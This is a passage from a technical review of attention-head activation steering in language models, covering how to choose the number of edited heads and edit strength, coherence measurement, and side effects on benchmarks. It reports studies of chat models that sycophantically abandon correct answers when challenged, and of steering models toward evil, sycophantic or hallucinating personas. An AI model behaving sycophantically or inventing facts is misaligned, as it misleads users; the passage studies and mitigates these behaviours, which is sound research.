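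Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, edited an earlier stage of the head's computation by adding vectors to the queries and keys, which determine how much attention a head gives to each token. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to answer each question from 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers ranked the model's 672 heads by how much attention each gave to that document. Only 37 gave it more than a tenth of their attention on average.

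They trained a query vector and a key vector for each head to increase that attention, then varied the number of heads edited (K) and the strength of the edit (α). Accuracy was 59.4% without an edit and peaked at 67.1% with 20 heads (3% of the total) and α = 0.3. At α = 1, it dropped to 45.8%. With a positive α, editing more than 20 heads always gave lower accuracy than editing 20.

These vectors were also trained, but accuracy fell as K grew instead of levelling off as it did in LoFiT. The training objective probably explains the difference. Each head's vectors were trained to maximise its attention to the relevant document, not the accuracy of the model's answer, so training did not keep the vectors short in heads that didn't help the answer. LoFiT's plateau seems to require training all the offsets jointly on the final output.

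In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues specified which document was relevant and directly increased attention to it. Accuracy again peaked with 20 heads, at 91.6%. Editing 600 heads at the strongest setting lowered accuracy below the unedited model's. At a milder setting, editing fewer than 20 random heads barely changed accuracy and editing 50 lowered it, but editing more than 400 worked about as well as editing the same number of top-ranked heads. The comparison is not meaningful at that size, because a random choice of 400 out of 672 heads includes about 60% of the top-ranked ones.

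### Finding K by knockout or learning it

The methods above rank the heads but still need a sweep to choose K. A knockout test can narrow the range of K to sweep. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied chat models that apologise and change a correct answer when the user questions it. For each head, they replaced its output with its output from a prompt in which the user agreed, and measured how much this lowered the model's preference for apologising. About 4% of the heads had a noteworthy effect.

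Chen and colleagues then disabled these heads step by step, replacing each one's output with its average over the prompts without a challenge. The rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%. The number of disabled heads at which such a rate stops falling is a reasonable upper estimate of K, and it can be found without choosing offsets or α. But disabling a head is different from adding an offset to its output, so the estimate still needs to be checked with the actual edit. Chen and colleagues trained the weights of the top K heads instead of adding offsets, and chose K with an ordinary sweep.

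*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) used this method to select 32 of a model's 576 heads and compared them with 32 random heads as a control. The sycophantic fraction was 0.43 after zeroing the selected heads and 0.59 after zeroing the random ones, so the selected heads contributed more to sycophancy.

A sparsity penalty can replace K altogether. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, gave every head both a trained scaling vector m and a trained offset a, each with a gate g between 0 and 1:

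z′ = (1 + g₁m) ⊙ z + g₂a

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. When both gates are zero, the head is unedited. The training loss adds a penalty of λ times the expected number of open gates, so a gate stays open only if its edit improves performance on the task enough to outweigh the penalty. Training starts with all heads, and the less useful ones gradually drop out. LoFiT, by contrast, fixes its list of heads before it trains the offsets.

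With 200 training examples per task, this method, called JoLA, scored well above LoFiT.

| Model and task | Unedited | LoFiT | JoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense reasoning | 53.7 | 56.2 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam-style questions | 40.0 | 27.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, commonsense reasoning | 78.7 | 69.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam-style questions | 37.2 | 43.1 | 51.6 |

In two of the four rows, the model did worse with LoFiT than with no edit. However, Lai and colleagues averaged results over five hyperparameter settings, which penalises a method that is sensitive to its settings even if it does well at the best one. JoLA also scales the heads' outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learning K. Researchers who use gates still have to choose λ, and they should still report how many heads remain in the edit.

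### A procedure for choosing K

The reported optima cluster between about 1% and 10% of the heads, so a sweep should cover that range and extend somewhat beyond it. For a model with 1,024 heads, suitable values are 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, with all 1,024 as a reference point. Doubling the number of heads, K, at each step works well when heads next to each other in the ranking have almost the same score. If the best value is at either end of the sweep, the sweep should continue in that direction. Only validation data should be used to choose K.

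α needs its own search at every K. A good starting point keeps the total edit about the same size. When K doubles, this means dividing α by a number between √2, for offsets at right angles, and 2, for offsets that all point the same way. From 48 heads at α = 15, the starting value for 96 heads would lie between 7.5 and 10.6. Measuring the total edit in each layer gives a better estimate. The search should then include values on both sides, for example from half to twice the starting value. For trained offsets, the researcher has to retrain at each K and search over the learning rate instead.

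Each K then has its own dose-response curve, and the fairest way to compare them is at equal damage. The researcher can pick one level of KL divergence, find the α that produces it at each K, and compare the gains there. If each K is compared at its own best True\*Info instead, one K may score higher only because more damage was allowed.

Every K in the sweep also needs a control with the same number of random heads and offsets computed in the same way. Basile and colleagues ran a good version of this control, matching the number of heads in each layer, excluding all the selected heads, and repeating it with 10 different random sets. Without matched layers, the selected heads could do better because of the depth of the edit rather than the particular heads chosen. The random heads should also get their own search over α, or at least a total edit of the same length. If they do as well as the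 selected heads, the ranking has added nothing, and the behaviour is probably easy to produce from almost anywhere in the model.

K is probably too small if the best α is always at the top of its range, or if the text breaks down before the behaviour has changed much. Another sign is that dropping a single head changes the result noticeably. With trained offsets, the training loss can stay high at every learning rate if K is too small.

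K is probably too large if the gain at equal KL divergence has stopped rising as heads are added, or if probes on the last heads added have accuracy close to chance. Another warning sign is that editing random sets of K heads damages the model. Removing the lower-ranked half of the heads and searching for α again tests this directly. If the scores change no more than they normally vary between runs, the smaller set is better.

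## Checking fluency and coherence

Edits with equal KL divergence can differ in whether the model still writes readable text. One edited model may have adopted a new tone while another repeats a single phrase. Telling them apart requires measuring the text itself. Each common measure misses some kind of damage, and perplexity and exam accuracy can both look normal after the text has become incoherent.

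### What each measure misses

A small rise in cross-entropy on web text doesn't rule out broken answers. When cross-entropy is measured, the model predicts each token from coherent text it didn't write. When it generates an answer, it continues from its own words, so one odd phrase can lead to another until the answer starts repeating itself.

Researchers can instead measure the perplexity of the generated text. The unedited original, or a separate model, reads the answers, and the score shows how predictable it finds them. But predictable text is not always good text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, used OLMo2-13B as the reader and give these examples:

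| Generated text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.3 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots as a source of vitamin A | 5.2 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.4 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.5 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 |

The nonsense has the lowest perplexity and a well-formed question has the highest. Short texts tend to have high perplexity because the model computing it has little context for predicting each word.

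The examples come from a comparison of prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods. The researchers used these methods to make four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, write about each of 60 concepts, and a judge model rated the fluency of the writing from 0 to 2. Over 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was zero, partly because fine-tuned models wrote fluent but unusual prose, which raised their perplexity. Perplexity may be more useful within one model as α rises, because the style varies less, but a sudden fall in perplexity can be as bad a sign as a sudden rise.

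Repetition is easier to count. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. One steered model repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Written twice, that sentence has 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.30. In the same 48 combinations, this ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency, the highest of any measure that needs little computation. A related score, Distinct-2, counts different pairs of neighbouring words. Both scores tend to fall as a text gets longer, even in good writing, so they are comparable only between answers of similar length. They also miss nonsense with a varied vocabulary. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the type-token ratio would detect subtler damage than the loops in their data.

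A judge model can detect varied nonsense, but its score depends on its instructions. The fluency judge in that study was told to ignore relevance, so a well-written answer to the wrong question could get full marks. It gave the same score as a human reader on 1,004 of 1,188 texts. Its linear kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62.

### Coherence can collapse while exam scores hold

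*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper, tested whether editing a few heads damages text less than editing a whole layer. It steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards or away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts when unsure), humorous, passionate and "loser" (defeatist).

For each persona, they wrote or borrowed five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. One prompt in each pair asked for the trait and the other for its absence. The model answered 20 questions under all ten prompts. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer and used these averages to compute a difference-of-means direction. They multiplied the raw difference by α and added the result at every token of the model's answers to 20 other questions. GPT-4.1-mini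 rated each answer from 0 to 100 for both the trait and coherence.

On their coherence scale, 0 means text that isn't valid English, 50 means a rambling answer that makes some sense, and 100 means an answer with no sign of confusion. Three people checked the judge by picking the more coherent text in each of 60 pairs, and they agreed with it 91.7% of the time. Every pair set a text scoring above 80 against one scoring between 10 and 30, so the check confirms that the judge can recognise severe incoherence but gives little evidence that it can distinguish an 85 from a 78.

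The first experiments edited whole layers, using those that earlier work on personas had found most effective. Stronger edits reduced coherence whether they amplified or suppressed a persona, but coherence fell sooner and more steeply with amplification. The next table shows single answers from Qwen at increasing edit strengths, where the edit amplifies a persona already specified in the system prompt.

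| α | Humorous: trait | Humorous: coherence | Defeatist: trait | Defeatist: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 78 | 54 | 90 |
| 1 | 91 | 46 | 89 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 87 | 11 | 90 | 59 |
| 2 | 69 | 2 | 95 | 53 |
| 2.5 | 56 | 0 | 96 | 37 |

In the humorous answer, which was supposed to explain recycling, raising α from 0 to 1 added 3 points of humour but lowered coherence by 33. By α = 2.5 the text was mostly the word "like", yet the judge still gave it 56 for humour. The defeatist answer's trait score kept rising as the answer rambled more. A researcher who looked only at trait scores would have chosen the strongest setting. The unedited humorous answer scored only 78 for coherence, so the persona itself can also account for part of a low score.

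Standard tests mostly failed to detect the collapse. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent, probably because a multiple-choice exam requires so little text that the model has no chance to drift. Izawa and colleagues computed perplexity by feeding the answers back into the unedited model. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally for edits in both directions, although coherence fell much faster in one of them. In Llama, it followed coherence more closely. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions, declined modestly, and only at strengths above those where coherence had already dropped.

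### Finding three heads in one layer

Izawa and colleagues suspected that whole-layer edits do damage because the residual stream mixes the outputs of all earlier layers. A difference of means computed there would include a lot besides the persona, and a large α would amplify all of it. They therefore looked for where the persona first appears.

They computed a persona vector at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward layer, then compared the vectors' directions from layer to layer. In the residual stream, the direction changed gradually at first, turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen, layer 14 in Llama), and stayed almost constant after that. For ordinary conversation, the sharpest turns came at other layers, although Qwen's pattern looked somewhat similar. They also added persona vectors to the output of one layer at a time, at α = 2.5. This strengthened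 the trait substantially only at the attention layers they had identified, although layer 19 worked best for hallucination in Qwen.

Within that layer, they scored each head by how much it contributed to the layer's persona vector. If dₕ is the difference of means in the output of head h, and Wₕ is the head's block of the output matrix, then:

score of head h = (Wₕdₕ) · (Σ W_g d_g)

The sum runs over all heads g in the layer. A head gets a high score if it writes a long vector in the same direction as the layer's total, and a negative score if its vector points against that direction. Three heads per model stood out for all the personas: heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. The later edits for hallucination in Qwen used three other heads, in layer 19. Scoring heads by cosine, which ignores length, gave the same ranking. Anyone repeating the work on Llama should recompute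 the scores, because the paper lists both a head 0 and a head 32, and a layer with 32 heads can't have both.

The researchers also prompted the model to adopt the persona while setting the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, starting with the layer they had identified and continuing to two others. The trait score dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU accuracy stayed stable. Zeroing random heads did not cause a similar drop in the trait score.

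Three heads are about 0.4% of the heads in Qwen and 0.3% in Llama, fewer than most of the best-performing edits in other studies used. So few are enough possibly because the ranking method selects heads by what they write to the residual stream, whereas a probe can be accurate on a head that writes very little there.

### Comparing edits on a Pareto frontier

The main experiment compared five kinds of edit:

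- the residual stream after the feed-forward part of the layer
- the residual stream after the attention part
- the whole attention output, before it joins the stream
- the three heads
- the three heads plus one or two that write in the opposite direction

The edit had to bring out a persona under a neutral prompt in one condition and suppress a persona that the prompt asked for in the other. With six personas, this made twelve comparisons per model.

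The same α produces an edit of a different size at each site, so comparing sites at equal α would be meaningless. Instead, the researchers plotted the trait score against coherence for every strength and drew each site's Pareto frontier, the settings at which neither score can improve without the other getting worse. They reduced each frontier to one number by finding the best trait score among settings with coherence of at least c, then averaging this value over all c from 80 up to a shared maximum. The maximum is the lowest of the sites' best coherence scores, so every site has a value throughout the range.

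Suppose an edit reaches a trait score of 30 at a coherence of 95, 60 at 88, 75 at 82 and 90 at 60, and the shared maximum coherence is 95. The best trait score is 75 for coherence levels from 80 to 82, 60 from 82 to 88, and 30 from 88 to 95. The average is (2 × 75 + 6 × 60 + 7 × 30) / 15 = 48. The setting with a trait score of 90 doesn't affect the average because its coherence is below 80.

Editing the three heads gave the best score in 11 of the 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of the 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama all involved bringing out a safety-related persona (evil, sycophantic or hallucinating). In those three, editing the residual stream after attention scored best and editing the heads came second.

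The paper also reports a more conservative version of the score, based on the lower edge of each frontier. The next table gives the values of this version for bringing out each persona, with Qwen first and Llama second in each cell.

| Persona | Stream after feed-forward | Stream after attention | Attention output | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2 / 3 | 1 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 6 |
| Sycophantic | 10 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 25 / 13 | 32 / 23 |
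| Hallucinating | 26 / 27 | 43 / 33 | 45 / 25 | 60 / 26 |
| Humorous | 11 / 6 | 12 / 20 | 13 / 9 | 41 / 47 |
| Defeatist | 4 / 11 | 9 / 21 | 5 / 25 | 10 / 23 |
| Passionate | 90 / 83 | 92 / 91 | 92 / 78 | 93 / 93 |

The advantage is uneven, which the number of wins does not show. It is large for humour in both models and for hallucination in Qwen. For the passionate persona, most sites do nearly as well. No site could make either model evil while keeping the text coherent. On this version, two of the three exceptions on Llama disappear and a new one, the defeatist persona, appears, so the exact count depends on how one draws the frontier.

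The case for head edits is stronger when the aim is to suppress a persona. On the conservative score, the three heads ranked first in all twelve comparisons. They scored 89 for suppressing hallucination in Llama, while none of the three broader sites scored above 47.

Adding the opposing heads usually made the results worse. Izawa and colleagues had thought these heads might preserve coherence by limiting the style, but Qwen's conservative score for humour fell from 41 to 12 when the edit included them.

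### What the comparison says about location

Four of the five steering sites in Izawa and colleagues' study are the same place, because an offset on some heads or on the whole attention output ends up as a vector added to the residual stream just after attention. The edit to the whole attention output is a head edit with K equal to the number of heads in the layer, and the three-head edit keeps only the terms from the three most relevant heads. Izawa and colleagues present their result as evidence about where to steer, but these four edits differ only in the vector they add.

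The experiment shows that leaving out the other heads' contributions gives a cleaner direction, which fits the researchers' explanation that coarser vectors carry noise. It also means that a program could get the same benefit by adding the same vector directly to the residual stream, without editing any head.

The choice of strengths may have helped the head edits a little. The broader sites had 11 strengths, from 0.5 to 10, while the head edits had 13, up to 14, because the effect of head edits grew more gradually. The frontier includes only tested settings. If a broad edit goes from too weak to incoherent between α = 0.5 and α = 1, its best setting falls in that gap and is missed. Testing more strengths there would show how much of the head edits' advantage remains.

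The pattern was also less clear in two larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, edits to the attention output were effective in at least six layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, they were effective in three, and the best layer depended on the persona. Both models had a few high-scoring heads in each effective layer, but the scores predicted the effect of editing a head less well in Qwen. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models spread a function over more layers, but these two models also differ from the smaller ones in design, so size may not be the cause. Either way, a search that stops at the first promising layer could miss many of the relevant heads. Gemma did allow more room for error, since its coherence didn't drop even at the strength that maximised the trait.

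### Invented facts come before repetition

Studies of whole-layer edits show in more detail how text breaks down. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) tested 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. They added difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability at strengths from −5 to 5.

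As the edits got stronger, the models first made up facts that suited the edit, such as happy events that the article never mentioned, and then, at higher strengths, repeated words associated with the target. Every model lost substantial quality beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. Invented facts are harder to notice than repetition because they can appear in fluent sentences, so finding them requires comparing the summary with its source. Edits to sentiment caused far more of these inventions than edits to readability, which mostly change the wording.

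The safe range also depended on the attribute being edited. In Llama 8B, overlap with human-written summaries was stable for sentiment edits at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but fell substantially for toxicity edits above 1. Toxic language appeared only from a strength of about 2, so no toxicity edit produced it without reducing the overlap. Among the automatic measures of the text itself, word-level Distinct-2 was the most sensitive to edits of moderate strength.

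Combining the edit with a prompt reduced the strength required. In Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without one. At any given strength, the combination did more damage than the edit alone, but Braun and colleagues still found that it gave the best trade-off overall.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a wider range of targets, covering 50 behaviours from pirate talk to deception. They edited layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B at coefficients up to 20. As the coefficient increased, trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily from the start. The strength that maximises a trait therefore already reduces coherence somewhat. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before the text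 collapsed, so the limit depends partly on how well the direction is estimated.

On personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model (90.8 versus 87.9). Over all the behaviours, however, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The steering average covers all trials, which may include strengths that nobody would choose in practice, so it probably overstates how much a well-tuned edit reduces coherence.

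Fluent text can also mean that an edit had no effect. Macocco and colleagues applied versions of Inference-Time Intervention and contrastive activation addition to the attention outputs of all layers, in effect editing every head. Base models wrote about the target concept but lost fluency. Instruction-tuned models stayed fluent, but the edit mostly had no effect on them. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering. However, they compared methods without measuring quality over a range of strengths, so some of the resistance might be due to edits that were too weak. Izawa and colleagues also steered two instruction-tuned models effectively.

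Evidence on model size also conflicts. Braun and colleagues found that larger models responded better to steering and degraded less, while Macocco and colleagues found steering less effective in larger models. Neither group expressed steering strength as a share of the activation norm, so the models may have been steered at different relative strengths.

### Fluent answers to the wrong question

Changing where a model's heads attend tends to cause a different fault than adding a vector does. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduced InstaBoost, which multiplies the attention weight on the instruction's tokens by a factor M in every head, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The paper compared InstaBoost with whole-layer edits and with SpotLight, an earlier method that aims to give the instruction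 a minimum share of each head's attention. A judge scored fluency and relevance separately, each from 0 to 2.

In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to sound sad while explaining how it defines art.

| Method and strength | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means edit, 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Difference-of-means edit, 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| SpotLight, target share 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| SpotLight, target share 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
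| InstaBoost, M = 3 | 2 | 2 |
| InstaBoost, M = 19 | 1 | 2 |

The model repeated itself when the vector was too strong. When the SpotLight setting was too strong, it wrote readable sentences about its sadness but never discussed art. These are single answers, but the averages over the whole task followed the same pattern.

The formulas may explain why SpotLight does more harm. If a head gives the instruction only 0.1% of its attention because it has an unrelated function, InstaBoost with M = 19 raises that share to about 2%. SpotLight with a target of 0.4 raises it to about 29%, which takes attention away from the user's question.

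Guardieiro and colleagues chose the settings for their main comparison by maximising success on validation data while keeping average fluency at 1 or higher. A minimum like this excludes gibberish but still allows fluent answers that are off topic, so relevance needs a separate minimum.

### A checking procedure

The researcher uses a fixed set of questions that call for answers of at least a paragraph, since short answers can end before the text breaks down. The model answers them at every combination of K and α, with the same sampling settings and length limit. The comparison should also include the unedited model, both with and without a prompt that asks for the behaviour. Coherence can fall quickly over a narrow range of α, so after the first sweep the researcher should test extra strengths wherever coherence drops by more than about 10 points between neighbouring values.

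At each dose, the researcher should record:

- the judge's scores for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance, from three separate requests
- the type-token ratio or Distinct-2, along with the average length of the answers
- the perplexity of the answers under the unedited model, treating a large move in either direction as a warning
- cross-entropy and KL divergence on ordinary text
- the share of answers that the judge refused or failed to score

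The last item matters because dropping those answers can make a strong edit look better than it is. Bas and Novak, for instance, treated an answer as missing if the judge refused or put too little probability on a number. If the task has a source text, evaluators should also count claims that the source doesn't support.

A mean coherence score can hide a partial collapse. A mean of 80 could come from every answer scoring 80, or from four fifths scoring 100 and the rest being gibberish that scores 0. Reporting the share of answers that score below 50 distinguishes the two cases. Because judges are least reliable on small differences, someone should also read a sample of answers at each dose near the chosen limit, without knowing which setting produced them.

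A plot of the frontier should show coherence on the horizontal axis and the target behaviour on the vertical axis, with one labelled point for each pair of K and α. A point belongs to the frontier if no other setting is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Separate frontiers for each K, and for the same number of random heads, show whether a different choice of heads improves the trade-off or only gains on one axis by losing on the other. The plot should also include points off the frontier, because they show how close good settings are to bad ones.

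Researchers should set the minimum coherence score before looking at the trait scores. A minimum of 80 suits a model that normally scores 95, but it would reject the unedited model's humorous answer, which scored 78. In such cases, it makes more sense to allow a fixed drop, such as 5 points, from the score of an unedited model prompted to adopt the same persona. A second plot with relevance on the horizontal axis will show which settings produce fluent prose that doesn't address the question.

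## Checking general capability and unrelated behaviours

An edit can leave a model's writing fluent and still reduce its knowledge or change unrelated behaviours. Two studies tested Inference-Time Intervention, a head-level method, for this kind of harm on the same three unrelated benchmarks. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports gains on all three, while Yin and colleagues found losses.

### One method, opposite results

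Li and colleagues chose heads, directions and settings using TruthfulQA, then applied them unchanged to LLaMA-7B and tested it on three other benchmarks. Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries, TriviaQA's questions come from trivia enthusiasts, and MMLU covers 57 exam subjects. For the first two benchmarks, they asked GPT-4 to write a plausible false answer to each question. LLaMA-7B scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. Yin and colleagues used the same question files to test Llama 2-7B-chat.

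| Model and edit | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, unedited | 89.6 | 46.6 | 35.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, Inference-Time Intervention | 91.1 | 51.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat, unedited | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat, Inference-Time Intervention | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat, LoFiT | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat, RED | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat, LoRA | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |

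MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the disagreement there can't be due to chance in which questions it includes. Even if a fifth of the answers had switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the change would be only about 0.4 points. But a different sample of training questions would give different heads and directions, which could change the scores by more than that.

The remaining explanations are conjectures. The chat model may have had less to gain, because its developers had already trained it to answer carefully, and its unedited answers to TruthfulQA were true about twice as often as LLaMA-7B's. The edit did raise the chat model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA from 33.7% to 40.0%, but the improvement didn't carry over to other facts.

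The effective strength of the edit may also have differed. Both papers chose α = 15, but that setting disturbed Vicuna far more than Alpaca, even though the two models share a base model. The chat model's scores might therefore have risen at a lower α and fallen at 15. Running all three benchmarks at several values of α would test this.

The test conditions probably differed too. Without any edit, the chat model scored 13 points lower than LLaMA-7B on TriviaQA but 16 points higher on Natural Questions. If one model knew more, it should have scored higher on both. The prompts or the chat model's handling of a bare question may explain the mismatch. For MMLU, the papers cite versions of the testing software from 2021 and 2023.

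Some of LLaMA-7B's gain may also be the intended effect rather than a side effect. Its 46.6% on Natural Questions is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose GPT-4's false answers slightly more often than the correct ones. A direction computed from TruthfulQA should make such plausible falsehoods less likely. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that MMLU scores improved most because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's.

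Like MC1, all three tests compare prepared answers, so they can't detect a rise in evasive replies.

### Why trained offsets held up better

LoFiT, which trains the offsets, edited 96 heads in this test and trained about 12,000 numbers. It raised MC1 to 54.5% and kept performance on all three benchmarks. RED, which edits every head and trained about 262,000 numbers, reached almost the same MC1 (54.0%) but lost 4.9 points on MMLU. Editing the other 90% of heads had looked harmless on the target tasks, so the target scores alone would not have shown this loss. RED also rescales the head outputs, which may explain part of the loss.

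Yin and colleagues suggest that LoFiT generalises well because it changes so few parameters. LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, changed about 4.2 million parameters and lost 3 points on TriviaQA. But a small edit doesn't guarantee good generalisation, since Inference-Time Intervention also edits few heads and lost points on every benchmark.

The training objective may also matter. The three trained methods used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour true answers over false ones while limiting how far it drifts from the original model. Inference-Time Intervention has no such limit, which could help explain its losses, but not the difference between LoFiT and RED.

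### Eleven side effects in one suite

Knowledge tests cover only part of what an edit can damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to bring a given concept into answers to ordinary instructions, and most were tested on 500 concepts. The methods included fixed directions (such as the difference of means), trained edits, and vectors generated by a separate network. Prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning served as baselines.

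The single-site methods edited the residual stream at layer 20. The paper's catalogue lists Inference-Time Intervention, but the researchers didn't test it. Their results therefore mainly concern whole-layer edits.

They measured eleven side effects:

- relevance and fluency, each rated from 0 to 2 by a judge model
- accuracy on MMLU, on SuperGLUE (a set of language-understanding tasks), on easy competition mathematics, and on a two-option TruthfulQA
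- obedience to checkable instructions on IFEval
- two measures of social bias
- the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, and the share of harmless requests that the model refused

The composite cost is the average loss, with each loss divided by the range of its scale:

composite cost = (1/11) Σ (loss on measure j ÷ range of measure j)

A cost of 0.05 could mean that every measure fell by 5% of its range, or that one fell by 55% and the rest stayed the same. Improvements count as negative losses, so they can hide losses on other measures. If an edit made the model refuse more often, unsafe answers might fall by 20 points while refusals of harmless requests rose by 20, and the two changes would cancel out. Researchers should report the separate scores next to the composite.

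For methods with an adjustable strength, the composite cost generally rose as the concept became more prominent. A-PSR, which edits every layer and learns how strongly to act on each token, had the strongest effect among the highlighted methods. At its chosen setting, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points out of 2 in the smaller model, with a composite cost of 0.11, and by 1.30 points in the larger model, with a composite cost of 0.12.

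Each side effect is measured as an average over many edits. For instance, the MMLU score at one setting is based on 10,000 answers, but only 20 for each concept. One wrong answer changes a concept's score by 5 points, so we can use the suite to compare methods but not to establish that any particular edit is safe.

### Low doses that improve unrelated scores

Some weak edits improved scores unrelated to the concept they targeted. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of edits to Gemma-2-2B and measured MMLU again. Some of the gains disappeared or became losses. If small disturbances helped in general, these gains would have appeared in both directions, so they probably came from a link between the targeted concept and the MMLU questions.

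Reversing the sign also separates the two kinds of side effect predicted by theory, one proportional to α and one proportional to α². If S(α) is the score at strength α, then for small edits:

proportional part = (S(α) − S(−α)) / 2

quadratic part = (S(α) + S(−α)) / 2 − S(0)

Suppose an unedited model scores 40 on MMLU, an edit raises this to 41, and the reversed edit lowers it to 37. The proportional part of the edit's effect is then +2 points and the quadratic part is −1. Doubling the dose would change these to +4 and −4, returning the score to 40. Tripling it would give +6 and −9, lowering the score to 37. These forecasts hold only while the approximation does, but they show why a gain at a low dose is no evidence that a higher dose is safe.

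The same test would help with the disagreement over Inference-Time Intervention. If reversing the edit lowered LLaMA-7B's MMLU score, the original gain would depend on the edit's direction. If the original and reversed edits both raised the score, the cause would more likely be something else, such as how answers are extracted from the model's output.

### Prompting as the baseline

In both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a higher composite cost. The prompting baseline used another model to write a short instruction for each concept and placed it before the user's request.

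The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on 50 concepts, with one fixed strength per method. All changes are on a scale from 0 to 2, and the second number in each cell is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept: English / other | Loss of relevance: English / other | Loss of fluency: English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 / 1.08 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.04 / 0.03 |
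| A-PSR | 1.41 / 1.42 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.14 / 0.20 |

The difference-of-means edit had less than half the effect of prompting and a much larger loss of relevance. This is the most worrying result for head edits, which often use the same kind of direction. The loss of relevance was also larger in other languages, although the concept remained just as prominent, so a test in English alone would have missed the increase.

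The finding about prompting doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights for each model. In more than 99.8% of them, no method had both a stronger effect and smaller side effects than prompting. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one, so someone who cares mainly about one capability may prefer a steering method.

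The task also favours prompting. A chat model can easily follow an instruction to mention a concept, but an instruction to be truthful doesn't specify which of its answers are false. Even so, few-shot prompting beat Inference-Time Intervention on TruthfulQA in LLaMA-7B, so every edit should have to outperform prompting.

### How one behaviour affects 66 others

Benchmarks don't measure whether a model has become wordier, less likely to admit uncertainty, or more likely to take initiative. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured changes of this kind in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its list of 67 behaviours covers areas such as coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety.

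For each behaviour, the researchers added a difference-of-means direction to the residual stream at one middle layer, at every token. The edit reliably changed 52, 52 and 47 of the targeted behaviours in the three models. They then steered with each of these directions at five strengths on 96 prompts, taking four answers each time. A judge model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. For each pair of steered and rated behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the ratings and calculated the total change over the range of strengths.

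They limited that range to strengths at which every sampled answer passed a check for repetition and its perplexity under the unedited model rose by no more than 20%. The side effects they found therefore occur in readable text that would pass many coherence checks.

After correction for testing thousands of pairs, between 33% and 50% of them showed a significant side effect. Each steered behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and the largest exceeded one point. In a small control, random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength.

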